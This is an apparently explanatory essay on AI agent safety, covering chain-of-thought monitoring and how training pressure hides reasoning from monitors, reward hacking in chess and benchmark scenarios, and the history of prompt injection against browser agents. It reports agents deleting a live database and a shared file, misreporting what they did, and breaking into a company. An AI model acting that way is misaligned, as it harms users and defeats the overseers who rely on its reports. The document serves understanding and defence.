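These tests also use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without writing much. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), about 40 researchers, including David Luan and Daniel Kokotajlo, considered harder tasks. They distinguished models that tend to write out their reasoning from models that have to. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the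 text, where a monitor might detect it. But the text may not contain all the relevant reasoning, and some harmful actions require little reasoning.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues provided practical evidence for such monitoring too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during coding tasks. They found that this could detect reward hacking far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

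Korbak and colleagues warned that this advantage was fragile and that training that acts directly on the reasoning could make it less faithful. Google later found an example in a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

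Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. If hacking grew in proportion to its signs, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who looked only for hacking words would think the problem had shrunk, even though the number of unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

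A change of architecture could also leave monitors with less of a model's reasoning to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning without writing it out.

By the end of 2025, the expectation that people could see why an agent acted had proved partly right. Written reasoning often revealed misbehaviour, but reasoning that looked innocent was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Editing an agent's thoughts did not become a normal way to correct it. OpenAI didn't show users the full reasoning of its models, and people usually corrected a coding agent by sending it another message.

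### Harmful actions in the outside world

The ReAct paper warned in its ethics statement that a language model connected to the web or the physical world might look up private information or take harmful actions. It said researchers should consider these risks before designing larger experiments. Adept acknowledged that its systems could cause harm, and planned to limit misuse with machine-learning techniques and "careful, staged deployment".

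In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to make changes. The agent also incorrectly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's context, which the model could fail to follow. Keeping the databases separate protects the live data even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

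Agents can also cause trouble by pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs.

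In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test showed the same kind of behaviour against a real company when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Ward, by that summer such behaviour had involved at least three AI laboratories, as well as companies that had never agreed to take part. Ward also pointed out that people could switch off the safeguards meant to prevent it.

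The 2022 warning was right. Yao and Cao had kept their experiments safe by giving the agent no access to anything dangerous. The harm in 2026 came from an experiment whose limits had failed.

Incidents like these don't show how often agents misbehave. The AI safety firm Gray Swan has tried to measure this with 25 scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

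The gap between the models suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, at least in tests. But models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and 25 scenarios can't cover everything an agent might do with access to a company's systems. The headline of Cawley (2026) gives the reason to care about small cases such as the deleted file: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

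### Text that takes control of an agent

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 could abandon a translation if the passage contained a different instruction. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) called this problem prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Neither Adept's announcement of ACT-1 two days later nor ReAct's ethics statement mentioned it.

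In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a username. Careless software pastes the username into its own command, and the database runs both. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database never treats the username as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but a GPT-3 model that already accepted instructions and input separately was still vulnerable. By April 2023, he thought such a fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing architecture. A language model processes its instructions and the text it is working on together, and nothing reliably stops it from following instructions in that text.

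Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. People had already used it to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot post absurd accusations. A filter that stopped 99% of attacks wouldn't satisfy him, because someone would eventually find one that got through. Each new version of a model might also have new weaknesses, so developers would have to test their defences again.

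A hijacked Twitter bot is mostly embarrassing, but an agent that reads web pages written by strangers is more dangerous if it can also open the user's email or spend money. An attacker doesn't need to break into the user's computer, because text on a page the agent visits may be enough to make it send private information elsewhere.

Anthropic measured the risk in August 2025, when it began testing a version of Claude that worked in the Chrome browser. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's new defences and 11.2% with them. In November, the company reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with further defences, but said this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

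If attacks succeed independently, an attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success after six attempts at the 11.2% rate, or after 69 attempts at 1%. The lower rate is a large improvement for a user who rarely meets a hostile page, but an attacker can try many wordings in private and then use a successful one against many people.

After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem in a post that Willison discusses in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). In December, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Willison's 2022 warning was therefore still right at the end of 2025, even though attacks had become much harder to carry out.

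Atlas also let users run the agent without logging it in to their accounts. Much like ReAct's website restrictions, this limits the damage by giving a hijacked agent less to misuse, but it also prevents the agent from doing tasks that require a login, such as answering the user's email.
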